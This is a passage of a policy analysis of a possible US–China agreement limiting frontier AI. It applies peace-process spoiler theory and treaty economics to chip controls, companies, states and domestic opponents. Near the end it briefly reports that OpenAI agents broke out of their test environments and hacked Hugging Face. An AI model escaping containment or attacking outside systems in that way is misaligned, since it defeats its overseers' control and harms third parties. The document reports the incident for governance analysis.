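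Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva channel mainly on its staffing. Diplomats and White House officials ran it without support from an institution that had both technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. Staffing is a plausible cause, but its effect is hard to separate from that of politics. The incoming administration had campaigned against its predecessor's AI policy and might have closed a better-staffed channel too. Dividing responsibility among agencies may also help once an agreement exists, because agencies whose budgets and jobs depend on it have a reason to defend it.

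### New chip controls before Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The rule closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent American chips abroad without importing them. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify who is using their chips (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Exporters also need licences to sell advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Systems for online shops and social media are exempt (Reuters, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026).

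The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the trade negotiations that the AI dialogue with China grew out of, and he described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. Earlier that month he had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to a CNN report on the administration's divisions over chip sales, relayed by ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The Treasury was therefore pursuing an understanding with China and a tougher chip policy at the same time. Reuters noted that Trump often takes punitive action on technology before such meetings, so the timing may have been a bargaining tactic.

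The controls could slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas compute, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another company, Z.AI, may have to postpone its next flagship model until 2027. Part of that delay is because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

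Chip controls make a race less attractive to China and more attractive to the United States. Suppose they cut w in the stability condition from 4 to 2 for China and raise it from 4 to 6 for the United States, while the agreement stays worth 10 to both. With D at 0.9, China's limit rises from 54 to 72 and America's falls to 36. Because the agreement lasts only while both comply, the lower American limit makes it weaker overall. This assumes the agreement would lift the controls on China. If they stayed in place, v would fall for China too, which would give it less reason to comply.

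The controls did not stop Xi and Trump from discussing AI guardrails, and Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader before. But the talks required little of either side, so they are a weak test of whether a real limit on AI could survive the same controls. The trade truce also runs out on 10 January 2027, and nothing announced so far would protect an AI agreement from a new trade dispute.

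Beijing would probably want relief from US export controls on AI chips as part of any agreement to limit training, and Trump may not be able to promise it. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the new restrictions as an interim final rule, which the administration can revise without a vote in Congress. It could not revise a statute that way. The House has already passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed that Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. If such bills become law, a president could sign an agreement with Xi and be unable to carry out the American side of it.

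## Who would spoil an AI agreement, and could they break it?

An AI agreement between two powers can fail even if both governments keep their word. A company can publish the kind of model that the two powers agreed to keep private. A country outside the agreement can let a laboratory train a model that both have banned, and Congress can stop a president from delivering what he promised Xi. Some of these actors would want to wreck the agreement, but others would only be doing business or using their legal rights.

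### Stedman's theory of spoilers

In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (2000, based on his 1997 article), Stedman argued that peace processes create spoilers. During a war there are only combatants, but once two of them publicly commit to a deal, anyone who would lose from it has something to attack.

An inside spoiler signs the agreement but does not carry it out. It usually works by stealth, complying enough to look sincere while keeping the means to fight. An outside spoiler never signs, either by choice or because the others kept it out, and it tends to use open violence, such as killing moderates or timing massacres for when the talks are making progress.

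Spoilers also differ in what they want. A limited spoiler has a specific demand, such as a share of power or safety for its followers, though it may fight very hard for it. A total spoiler wants all the power and will not change its mind. A greedy spoiler asks for more when it has little to lose by asking, and for less when it has more to lose.

Stedman describes three ways for custodians, the outsiders who look after a settlement, to respond to a spoiler. Inducement means giving the spoiler what it demands. Socialization means setting standards of behaviour, then using persuasion, rewards and penalties to get the spoiler to meet them. Coercion means punishing the spoiler or reducing its power to do harm. Stedman recommends inducement for limited spoilers, socialization for greedy ones and coercion for total ones. The wrong choice can make things worse, because a total spoiler uses concessions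 to prepare for the next fight.

### One success and one failure

The Khmer Rouge, whose earlier rule of Cambodia had killed nearly two million people, signed the Paris peace accords with three other factions in October 1991. By June 1992 it was refusing to disarm. It wanted the United Nations mission to dismantle its main rival's administration and drive out ethnic Vietnamese. The mission's deputy commander favoured a show of force. Its head, Yasushi Akashi, feared that fighting would split the governments that supported the mission. He chose what Stedman calls the "departing train" strategy, in which the election would go ahead on schedule whether or not the Khmer Rouge took part.

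Akashi's force commander moved peacekeepers to protect the vote and also used soldiers from the other factions. China and Thailand, the Khmer Rouge's patrons, went along with economic sanctions and then publicly backed the election. The Khmer Rouge stepped up its attacks in the spring of 1993 but launched no offensive against the vote in May.

Stedman counts this as a success because the Khmer Rouge ended up weaker than its opponents, although it was still fighting. The custodians had watched the Khmer Rouge so closely that they overlooked its main rival, the State of Cambodia, which had also signed. When the State of Cambodia's party lost the election, its leaders alleged fraud and organised riots that threatened UN officials, and some declared one region independent.

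Rwanda's 1993 peace accords excluded the CDR, a party of Hutu extremists, but included no plan for stopping it. In January 1994 the UN commander, Roméo Dallaire, warned UN headquarters that militias were training for genocide and listing people to kill. He asked to search for hidden weapons, but headquarters told him to do so only with local authorities, some of whom were involved in the plot. The Security Council then threatened to withdraw the peacekeepers unless the parties carried out the accords. President Juvénal Habyarimana, who had been stalling, gave in and agreed on 6 April to install the transitional government. Assassins killed him that night, and the extremists began a genocide in which more than 800,000 people died.

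The threat to leave put pressure on a man who needed the peacekeepers and encouraged the people who wanted them gone. A threat to leave an AI agreement would have the same defect. If Washington threatened to withdraw because a Chinese company had copied an American model, it would put pressure on Beijing, which had wanted the agreement, and encourage the people in both countries who hoped it would collapse.

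### Motive or opportunity

Stedman's advice depends on knowing what a spoiler wants, which is often clear only afterwards. In Rwanda, analysts disagreed about whether Habyarimana was an extremist or a frightened man constrained by extremists. Stedman bases his theory on five cases from the 1990s, all overseen by the UN, and calls his findings provisional.

As an alternative, the political scientists Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major argued in *The Perils of Profiling* (2007) that parties behave according to their opportunities, so almost any of them will become greedy if it expects to gain more by fighting than it risks. Stedman's own example of success fits this explanation fairly well. China had stopped aiding the Khmer Rouge after the accords, and by the time of the election both of the group's patrons had turned to the other side. This reduced the group's chances of wrecking the vote,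 whatever it wanted.

For AI, opportunity is also easier to judge than motive. Analysts can estimate how many chips a laboratory has and how many months its models trail the best, but nobody can be sure what its founder wants.

The word "spoiler" also favours the people who made the agreement. Newman and Richmond (2006) warn in *Challenges to peacebuilding* that calling a group a spoiler can serve a political agenda, since not every settlement is fair to everyone it affects. They also widen the term to cover non-violent methods and distant backers, including multinational corporations. In a companion article, *Peace Building and Spoilers*, they add that some supposed spoilers have reasonable objections to the settlement and want to make it fairer.

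Their wider definition suits AI, but it makes it easy to accuse any critic of spoiling. People who argue, vote, lobby or sue are trying to change or end an agreement lawfully, whereas a spoiler defeats it while it is in force, by evading its limits or making them pointless. Some companies would make the limits pointless without meaning to harm the agreement. "Accidental spoiling", a phrase from the title of Roger Mac Ginty's chapter on Northern Ireland in the 2006 book, describes them better.

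### How a small incident can destroy trust

An attack that does little damage can still end an agreement, because it changes what each side believes about the other. *Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter, 2002) uses game theory to study two sides whose moderates want peace while extremists try to prevent it. After an attack, the victims cannot tell whether the other side's moderates were unable to stop it or unwilling. They are more likely to suspect that the moderates let it happen if those moderates seem strong enough to have stopped it. Extremists are therefore most likely to succeed when the moderates on their own side seem strong.

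Suppose, for illustration, that American officials think there is a 20% chance that Beijing never meant to keep an agreement. If Beijing is insincere, the chance that a Chinese company breaches the agreement in any year is 50%. If Beijing is sincere, the chance is 5% if it has firm control of its companies and 30% if its control is weak. After one breach, officials who believe that Beijing's control is firm should raise their estimate of bad faith from 20% to 71%, while those who believe that its control is weak should raise it only to 29%.

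The main case for the theory is the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Kydd and Walter explain in a later article that after Yasser Arafat won the Palestinian election of 1996, Israelis saw him as popular and strong enough to act against the militant group Hamas, so they took further attacks as a sign that he did not want to. One conflict is weak evidence for a general rule, but the reasoning does not depend on anything specific to this one.

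Both Beijing and Washington look strong in this sense. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in May that the government was consulting Google and OpenAI on when to release their models, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). If an American company broke an agreement next year, Chinese officials would find it hard to believe that Washington had been unable to stop it.

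Kydd and Walter recommend outside monitoring while both sides have their guard down. In an AI agreement, monitors could report both a breach and the government's response to it. If they could confirm that Beijing had fined the offending company and shut down its training run, Washington would have evidence of good faith that it could not easily get from Chinese statements.

### The firms that signed the White House Accord

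The six companies that signed the accord in September would become inside spoilers if they joined a wider agreement and then worked around it. They could hire a lenient auditor, split one large training run into several small ones, or move work to data centres in other countries. Some would lose more than others by complying.

Nvidia would sell fewer chips if governments capped training, but it could gain if the same agreement relaxed American export controls. Fudan University cites figures showing that China's share of Nvidia's revenue has fallen from more than 20% to around 5%. Nvidia is therefore a limited spoiler at most, because relaxing the controls, which Beijing probably wants anyway, would make up for part of Nvidia's loss.

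A cap would remove the most obvious way for the companies that train the leading models to stay ahead, but it would also spare them the cost of the next race. So far several of them have asked for restraint. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported the call. Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) proposes a law that would require frontier developers to accept risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside their laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

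Such support may depend on China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average. If American developers waited the proposed two to three months before each major step and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the American lead would be gone after about three steps. Chinese developers would probably slow down a little too, because some of them learn from American models. But an American company that accepts the wait today would have a strong reason to fight it once the lead was nearly gone. A US–China agreement would remove that reason.

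The same companies may oppose what Beijing would want in return. On 14 May, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing, Anthropic warned in a report that Chinese laboratories could use gaps in the export controls to come within a few months of American models. Such lobbying is ordinary and doesn't prevent Anthropic from complying with whatever the governments decide, but it could make an agreement harder to reach.

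Companies that cooperate on a slowdown also run a legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

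The subscribers are lawful opponents with a serious argument, because customers usually lose when rivals agree to hold back their products. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a new law, but not those who privately agree to produce less, so a voluntary pact between companies is more exposed to suits like theirs than a cap enacted by Congress. The suit could also make companies wary of the regular meetings on standards that the White House Accord calls for.

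Companies are easier to control than the rebel armies Stedman studied. The UN could not make the Khmer Rouge disarm, whereas the American government has already made Anthropic withdraw two models. But governments may not want to enforce the rules. Stedman observes that states that sponsor a spoiler are often slow to admit what it is doing, and Washington or Beijing might protect a favourite company in the same way.

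### Rival and smaller firms

A company that trains its models with a tenth of the compute allowed under a cap could keep scaling up while the leaders were held at the limit, so it might welcome the cap until it reached the limit itself. It would more likely object to the cost of compliance. If inspections and audits cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million.

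Axios (December 2026) reported in "AI leaders beg" that Trump's adviser Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies gain control of the rules that should restrain them. The charge is partly fair, but the plan covers frontier developers, and a wait before using a much stronger model mainly restricts companies that have one. If the final rules applied only above a high threshold, smaller companies would have little reason to spoil the agreement.

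Companies a few months behind the frontier have more to gain by getting round the rules, and distillation is one way to do it. According to Fudan University, the White House science office accused foreign actors, mostly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models before the Beijing summit. The office asked agencies and AI companies to share intelligence and coordinate their defences.

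The accusation comes from one side of the negotiations, but distillation would be a problem for a compute cap even if the American government had exaggerated its scale. Distillation lets a developer gain abilities without the training run they would otherwise require, so a Chinese company could respect a cap and still draw closer to its American rivals. Washington might regard this as cheating, and Beijing could reply that the text did not forbid it. An agreement that did not address distillation would give hard-liners in both countries an easy complaint.

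Distillers need access to the stronger model, so the easiest response is for its owner to detect and block them. Governments could also give rival companies a reason not to distill by letting them license less dangerous models at a fixed price.

### Developers of open-weight models

A cap on compute and a ban on publishing dangerous models would most hurt companies whose business depends on publishing their models. Many of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese. Programmers around the world build products on these developers' models because the models are cheap or free, and Fudan University points out that Chinese tools and cloud services may spread with them. A rule against publishing would therefore hurt China more than the United States, whose leading companies mostly sell access to models they keep private.

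A published model cannot be recalled. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from a research institute that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, Barnett (2026) sorts the ways governments could lose control of AI by how hard each would be to undo. He rates companies' political influence and states' refusal of inspections as reversible, but the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

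Open-weight developers have not yet undone any limit of this kind. Even Kimi K3 fell well short of the frontier in the British and American cyber tests. Hassabis said in January that leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind". If open models stay that far behind, restricting only the leading American companies would keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation for less than a year.

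A two-power agreement could cover Chinese developers through Beijing, which gives it a large advantage over any purely American rule. It could not cover a developer in France, South Korea or the Gulf. How soon that would matter depends on how fast the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls. The estimates Barnett collects range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The invented case at the start assumed that the need only halved each year, which is slower than any of these estimates and so favors the agreement.

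Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today. At the slow end of that range, training it would take about 11,000 chips after two years and 1,200 after four. At the fast end, it would take about 1,700 after one year and fewer than 30 after two. The two powers could slow this progress by restricting research as well as compute, because much of the world's frontier research happens in their countries. Barnett thinks no limit would last more than a few months without some such restriction, though he admits it would be hard to verify.

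### States with chips, factories or data centres

Excluded states would have less reason than a rebel army to attack an agreement, but they could do so in more respectable ways. They might lose sales of chips or equipment, or the chance to build their own AI industry. They would also have to live with limits that two foreign governments had chosen. They could respond by buying chips, hosting companies that wanted to escape the limits, or refusing to let inspectors in.

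A rich state could buy enough chips to train a frontier model. In May, the US government reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 for each, though Nvidia had not delivered any by late May. One company's quota falls within Barnett's range for training a frontier model, although a developer would need more H200s than newer chips. A Gulf government could place an order of that size if Washington allowed it.

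Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, could manage a few states that refused to comply. But if those states held enough untracked chips, the limits would be unenforceable. He also expects governments to stockpile chips if they see a ban coming. Long public negotiations between the United States and China might therefore encourage the stockpiling the agreement was supposed to prevent.

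So far these states have mostly gone along with the powers, as the Netherlands and Japan did over export rules. American lawmakers are trying to bring allies further into line through the MATCH Act, a bill on chip-making equipment. The foreign data centres that rented American chips to Chinese companies were using a gap in the American rules, and there was no agreement for them to spoil.

Most of these states look like limited spoilers. They want reliable supplies, access to good models and a say in the rules, all of which the two powers could offer. A better record of keeping promises might also help. Joshi and Quinn (2016), in *Watch and learn*, examined comprehensive peace accords since 1989 and found that governments that kept their promises to the groups that signed went on to face fewer armed challenges from other groups. They argue that groups outside the accord learn that the government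 can be trusted and that talking works better than fighting.

The explanation is plausible for a country such as Malaysia. If China kept to the limits and Washington eased its chip controls as promised, Malaysian officials would have a reason to expect fair treatment if they signed too. But in a civil war, a government strong enough to keep its promises may also be strong enough to deter other rebels, which could explain part of the result. Nilsson also found that the outsiders in the wars she studied mostly went on fighting. And a state that stays out because it profits from cheap chips and foreign laboratories would have more to gain from staying out if the agreement succeeded.

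### Political opponents at home

Instead of evading an agreement, domestic opponents can try to persuade their government to leave it. In the United States they can sue, refuse funds, win elections or pass laws that prevent a president from lifting export controls. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell China the most advanced chips, which China could copy and use to overtake the United States. Sacks praised the companies' voluntary accord in September and attacked Amodei's proposed law in November, so he seems to object to compulsion. That objection is limited, and negotiators could partly meet it by keeping new legal duties to a minimum.

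All of this is lawful opposition. If it counted as spoiling, so would a Senate vote against a treaty. The distinction also matters in practice, because nobody can undo the publication of a dangerous model, whereas Congress can reverse a bad vote a year later.

The line between opposing an agreement and spoiling it is harder to draw inside a government. An official who argues against the agreement in a meeting is doing the job, but one who delays inspection visas or hides a military data centre from the official list has become an inside spoiler. Inside spoilers did much of the damage in civil wars. Quinn and Sharif (2022), in *Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories*, found that three out of four comprehensive accords kept the peace among those who signed. When signatories resumed fighting in a war over control of the central government, they usually did so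 within a year of signing, and a faction of the government was usually responsible. Peace returned within a year in most of the countries where it had failed.

Those results suggest that the military and security agencies in Washington and Beijing deserve at least as much attention as foreign companies. They may also explain why spoilers look more dangerous in famous cases such as Rwanda than across a larger sample. But an AI agreement would be harder to restore than a ceasefire, because two powers that had raced for a year could not give back what they had learned.

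Opponents can also benefit when others spoil an agreement. Hamas stepped up its attacks before the Israeli elections of 1996 and 2001 to turn voters towards the more hard-line party, according to Kydd and Walter. If someone leaked a dangerous Chinese model weeks before the American election of November 2028, a candidate who wanted to leave the agreement would gain votes without having any part in the leak. In China, opponents cannot campaign in public, so they would be more likely to resist through slow or incomplete compliance.

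### Criminals

Criminals would lose very little by an AI agreement, because what they do is already illegal. They want the models, and few of them would care whether the agreement survived. Offering them concessions would be pointless. Stedman's alternative for total spoilers, carrying on without them and cutting their supplies, would suit them better. In Cambodia that meant tightening checks on the Khmer Rouge's trade in timber and gems across the Thai border.

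Criminals who use AI depend on stolen parameters, resold accounts and open-weight models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attacks by people with AI agents had risen markedly since September, and that the attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access (CyberScoop, "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks", November 2026). The agency found the attacks faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind. Almost no criminal group could train a frontier model, so the threat these groups pose to an agreement depends on what companies release or fail to protect.

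Both powers have an interest in stopping non-state actors, so these groups are the easiest target to agree on. Bessent said in May that the planned protocol would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Fudan University sees this as a shift in focus from the two states' rivalry to a threat they share. An agreement limited to this aim would require little of either military, and few companies would object.

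Criminals could still damage a broader agreement by accident. If a gang in China used a Chinese model to shut down American hospitals, many officials in Washington would suspect that Beijing had been unwilling to stop it, rather than unable. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September could help, provided Beijing used it to share evidence and then made arrests.

### Which spoilers each kind of agreement would face

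A two-power agreement deals fairly well with the companies that matter most now, since nearly all of them answer to one of the two governments. It leaves out other capable states and their companies, which would become more important as training became cheaper. An inclusive agreement would make many of those outsiders members, but members can also spoil an agreement, as Stedman's inside spoilers did. The Khmer Rouge signed the Paris accords and cooperated while it hoped the accords would return it to power.

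| Party | Under a two-power agreement | Under an inclusive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese companies | Their own governments can restrain them | The same, with more foreign inspectors to notice evasion |
| Open-weight developers in other countries | They may publish what they like | Their governments would have to restrain them |
| States with chips or data centres | They owe the two powers nothing | They accept limits and may gain a veto |
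| Political opponents in the United States | They can attack a deal with China | They can also attack foreign control of American companies |
| Criminals | Police in two countries have a duty to act | Police in many countries have one |

The value of bringing states in depends heavily on the rules for making decisions. Suppose five countries outside a two-power agreement each have an independent 5% chance per year of hosting a developer able to defeat its limits. The chance that at least one does is about 23% a year. If four of them joined an inclusive agreement and inspections cut each one's risk to 1%, the yearly chance would fall to about 9%.

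Now suppose that the members must lower the cap every year as training takes less compute, and that they decide by consensus. If each of the four newcomers independently has a 10% chance of blocking the change, there is a 34% chance each year that at least one will. One blocked year might do little harm. But if the compute needed for a dangerous model falls at least threefold a year, a cap left unchanged for three years would be at least 27 times higher than the members had intended, relative to what a dangerous model then needed.

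The negotiators could avoid this by letting a technical body lower the cap automatically, or by putting each reduction to a vote in which only the United States and China have a veto. Some of the excluded states would then have less reason to sign, because a say in the rules is part of what they want. The two powers would have to offer them something else. These states would probably value guaranteed access to chips most, but Washington would have to be willing to grant it.

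## Do broad agreements last longer only because they ask for less?

A large group that decides by consensus may struggle to tighten a cap on AI training. It may also start with a weak cap, because the states that care least about the limit have to accept it too. Several arms treaties with many members have lasted for decades, but a weak treaty can last because nobody has much reason to break it.

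### What good compliance can hide

States keep most of their treaty promises, and few treaties punish states that break them. In the early 1990s some lawyers and political scientists concluded that international agreements rarely need enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that states choose which treaties to sign. They imagined a school board member who finds that her district's orchestras hold 75% fewer rehearsals than a rival district's but make no more mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

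A treaty's depth is how far it makes its members depart from what they would have done anyway. If the largest training run anyone plans for next year takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, everyone would comply with a cap of 10²⁷ without changing their plans.

To show why depth matters, they modelled two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the injured country has to threaten longer retaliation. Two periods of retaliation can protect a cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. A deeper AI limit would probably work the same way. It would benefit both powers more, but each would also gain more by secretly breaking it, because a tightly restricted rival is easier to overtake.

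The arms treaties that Downs and colleagues reviewed mostly fit their theory. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty was far more ambitious and had the most violations. One Japanese cruiser and one Italian cruiser were each 20% larger than announced. The INF Treaty and the START agreements of the early 1990s required deep cuts but had no enforcement provisions, which counts against the theory, though Downs and colleagues point out that the Soviet system that had built those weapons was disappearing.

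SALT II had only two parties, so a small membership does not guarantee depth. The 1996 article suggested that states might do better to leave out governments likely to defect, so that the rest could set and enforce stricter rules. But its answer to whether states really have to choose between depth and breadth was "We do not know."

Two years later the same three authors were more confident that groups that start small become deeper than groups that start large. Their argument depends on voting. If eleven states choose a single limit by majority vote, the state in the middle, the sixth keenest on a strict limit, gets its way. If only the five keenest states form the agreement, the third keenest gets its way, and the limit is stricter.

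### Why large coalitions unravel

A state can also stay out and benefit from what the others do. In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the economist Scott Barrett worked out how many countries would sign a treaty that no outside authority can enforce.

Ten identical countries share a polluted sea. Each pays the full cost of its own clean-up, but all ten benefit. Those that sign the treaty choose the clean-up that is best for the signatories together, while each of the others chooses what is best for itself. The members all clean up more when a country joins and less when one leaves, which rewards joining and punishes leaving. The table shows each country's net gain in Barrett's example.

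| Countries that sign | Gain of each signatory | Gain of each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

With three signatories, an outsider's payoff is 6,200. Joining as the fourth member would reduce that to 5,600, so it stays out. The treaty stops at three countries and achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

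In another version, each additional bit of clean-up brings a smaller benefit, and the treaty can attract many countries. But when many countries share the problem, this happens only if full cooperation would achieve little more than no treaty. In a large group, one country's defection hardly hurts each of the others, so they have no reason to respond harshly, and a mild response deters countries only when they would gain little by defecting. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached the same pessimistic conclusion with a model in which countries deal with each other repeatedly and can renegotiate.

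This theory contains one of the better arguments for a two-power agreement. Barrett notes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that two patient countries that expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain full cooperation even if they are free to renegotiate, but that this may be impossible for three or more.

How far this applies to AI depends on how many countries would have to restrain themselves. Most states have no frontier developer to restrain, so their signatures would be easy to get and would be little evidence of the treaty's strength. If only five countries had to restrain themselves, Barrett's formula would still give three signatories, but they would achieve 45% of the possible gain instead of 12%. If only two or three had to, all of them would sign. The theory therefore favours a small agreement while few countries can train frontier models, and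 it predicts more trouble for any agreement as training becomes cheaper.

Pollution is an imperfect comparison for publishing AI models. Every country's clean-up helps a little, whereas a single published AI model can undo everyone else's restraint. A government that fears such a model gains nothing by letting its own companies publish one, so it has less reason to free-ride than a polluter does. But one government that doesn't share the fear could defeat a limit on publishing. The race for commercial and military advantage is closer to Barrett's model, because each country would like its rivals to slow down while it carries on.

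Barrett also describes how a trade threat can hold a large group together. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, banned trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. The threat was credible because members feared that production would move to those countries. It worked so well that members had not needed to carry it out. Payments to poorer countries made the arrangement fairer. Under such a threat, each country wants to join once enough others have. An AI agreement could refuse chips to non-members, as in Belfield's proposal, but only the few countries that control the supply could carry out the threat.

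### Letting members take on different duties

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced the supposed trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments to the assumption that every member must accept the same limit. If two countries are willing to cut their pollution sharply and a third is not, the two gain nothing by weakening their cuts to match the third's. They can cut sharply and accept a smaller cut from the third.

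His example has five countries. Without a treaty, four of them emit 1 unit of pollution each and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. If all five negotiate, the fifth cuts only to 1.34, but the others cut so much that the total falls to about 2.2. If the four leave the fifth out, the total is about 3.5. The four also cut less than in the larger treaty, so the broader agreement is also deeper. In his model, adding a country never makes the countries already invited do less, although the country proposing the treaty may keep some of the extra gain.

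Gilligan got this result partly by ruling out free riding. The fifth country would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from the others' cuts, but in the model no treaty takes effect until every invited country accepts. Real negotiators can write a similar rule. They did so for the nuclear test-ban treaty, which has still not taken effect.

He also accepts that some policies have to be the same for everyone. Euro countries share one money supply, so they had good reason to keep out governments that favored inflationary policies.

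An AI agreement would contain some duties that can vary between members and some that must be the same for all. Members could easily pay different fees, host different numbers of inspectors or have different deadlines, and they could also have different chip allowances. But a ban on publishing dangerous models has to apply everywhere, because anyone can download a model from the country with the weakest rule. A cap on training runs needs a common ceiling for a similar reason. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations, a country allowed 2 × 10²⁷ can build one. An agreement can therefore avoid the trade-off between broad membership and strict terms for many of its duties, but not for the limits that matter most. Even where duties can vary, unequal ones can create a grievance later, as Japan's smaller share of battleships did under the naval treaty.

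Evidence from actual treaties suggests that depth has several parts, which affect participation differently. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, studied more than 200 global environmental treaties. Precise obligations discouraged countries from joining, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes attracted more members. Barrett's reasoning implies that enforcement should have driven countries away, unless it was mostly too weak to worry them. The finding is encouraging for inspections, but an inspector in an AI laboratory would see much more that a government wants to hide than an environmental inspector does.

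The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the best-known attempt to combine many members with strong enforcement. Under the earlier trade agreement, any country could block a ruling against itself. When members agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made rulings and retaliation nearly automatic, which Downs and colleagues cite as evidence that deeper agreements need more enforcement. But since late 2019, the United States has kept the WTO's appeals court from working by blocking new judges. The WTO survives with more than 160 members, but because the court can't hear appeals, a country that loses a case can now often avoid the penalty by appealing.

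Even in theory, broad agreements do not always last long. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models treaties that build up a shared good such as a stable climate. In this model, narrow and deep agreements last long, while broad and shallow ones are short-lived. But the broad ones are better for the world as a whole and leave no country worse off. Although this is only one model, it suggests that the longer-lasting agreement is not necessarily the better one.

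### The broad AI processes in late 2026

None of the broad processes on AI has much depth yet, at least on frontier models.

| Process | Members | Binding? | What it requires | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN member states, with firms and civil society taking part | No | Meeting to discuss AI | China favours a UN role; the United States rejects any move towards global governance |
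| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | No | Reports on opportunities, risks and effects | The United States voted against the list of members; China supported it |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | More than a dozen states and the European Union have signed | Yes, for those that ratify it | Protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is used | The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified; China has not signed |
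| Network of AI safety institutes | About ten governments | No | Sharing test methods and testing models together | The United States helped to found it; China is not a member |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China in 2025 as open to all | No binding limits proposed | Coordinating rules and helping poorer countries to develop AI | China leads it; the United States opposes global governance of this kind |

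The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced the only one of these with legal force. Its convention leaves out national security and lets each state decide how to apply the principles to private companies. The United States pressed for loose terms on companies during the negotiations, got them, and signed under President Biden, but it has not ratified the convention. A company or a military laboratory could train a model of any size without breaching the convention.

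The Global Dialogue has the widest membership and requires the least of its members. It held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and its two chairs published an 18-page summary in September. According to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when the new chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities. The centre observes that including everyone gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything of substance. The forum could easily meet for thirty years, since it involves no commitments that a state could break.

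The Scientific Panel is useful despite its lack of force. In July it warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). In September it described how a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Such a panel can establish what happened in a public incident but has no right to inspect a laboratory.

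The incident channel between the United States and China is just as shallow. But the two-power track has a better chance of becoming deep, because it already includes the only two governments that would have to give up much.

### What Washington and Beijing want from the UN

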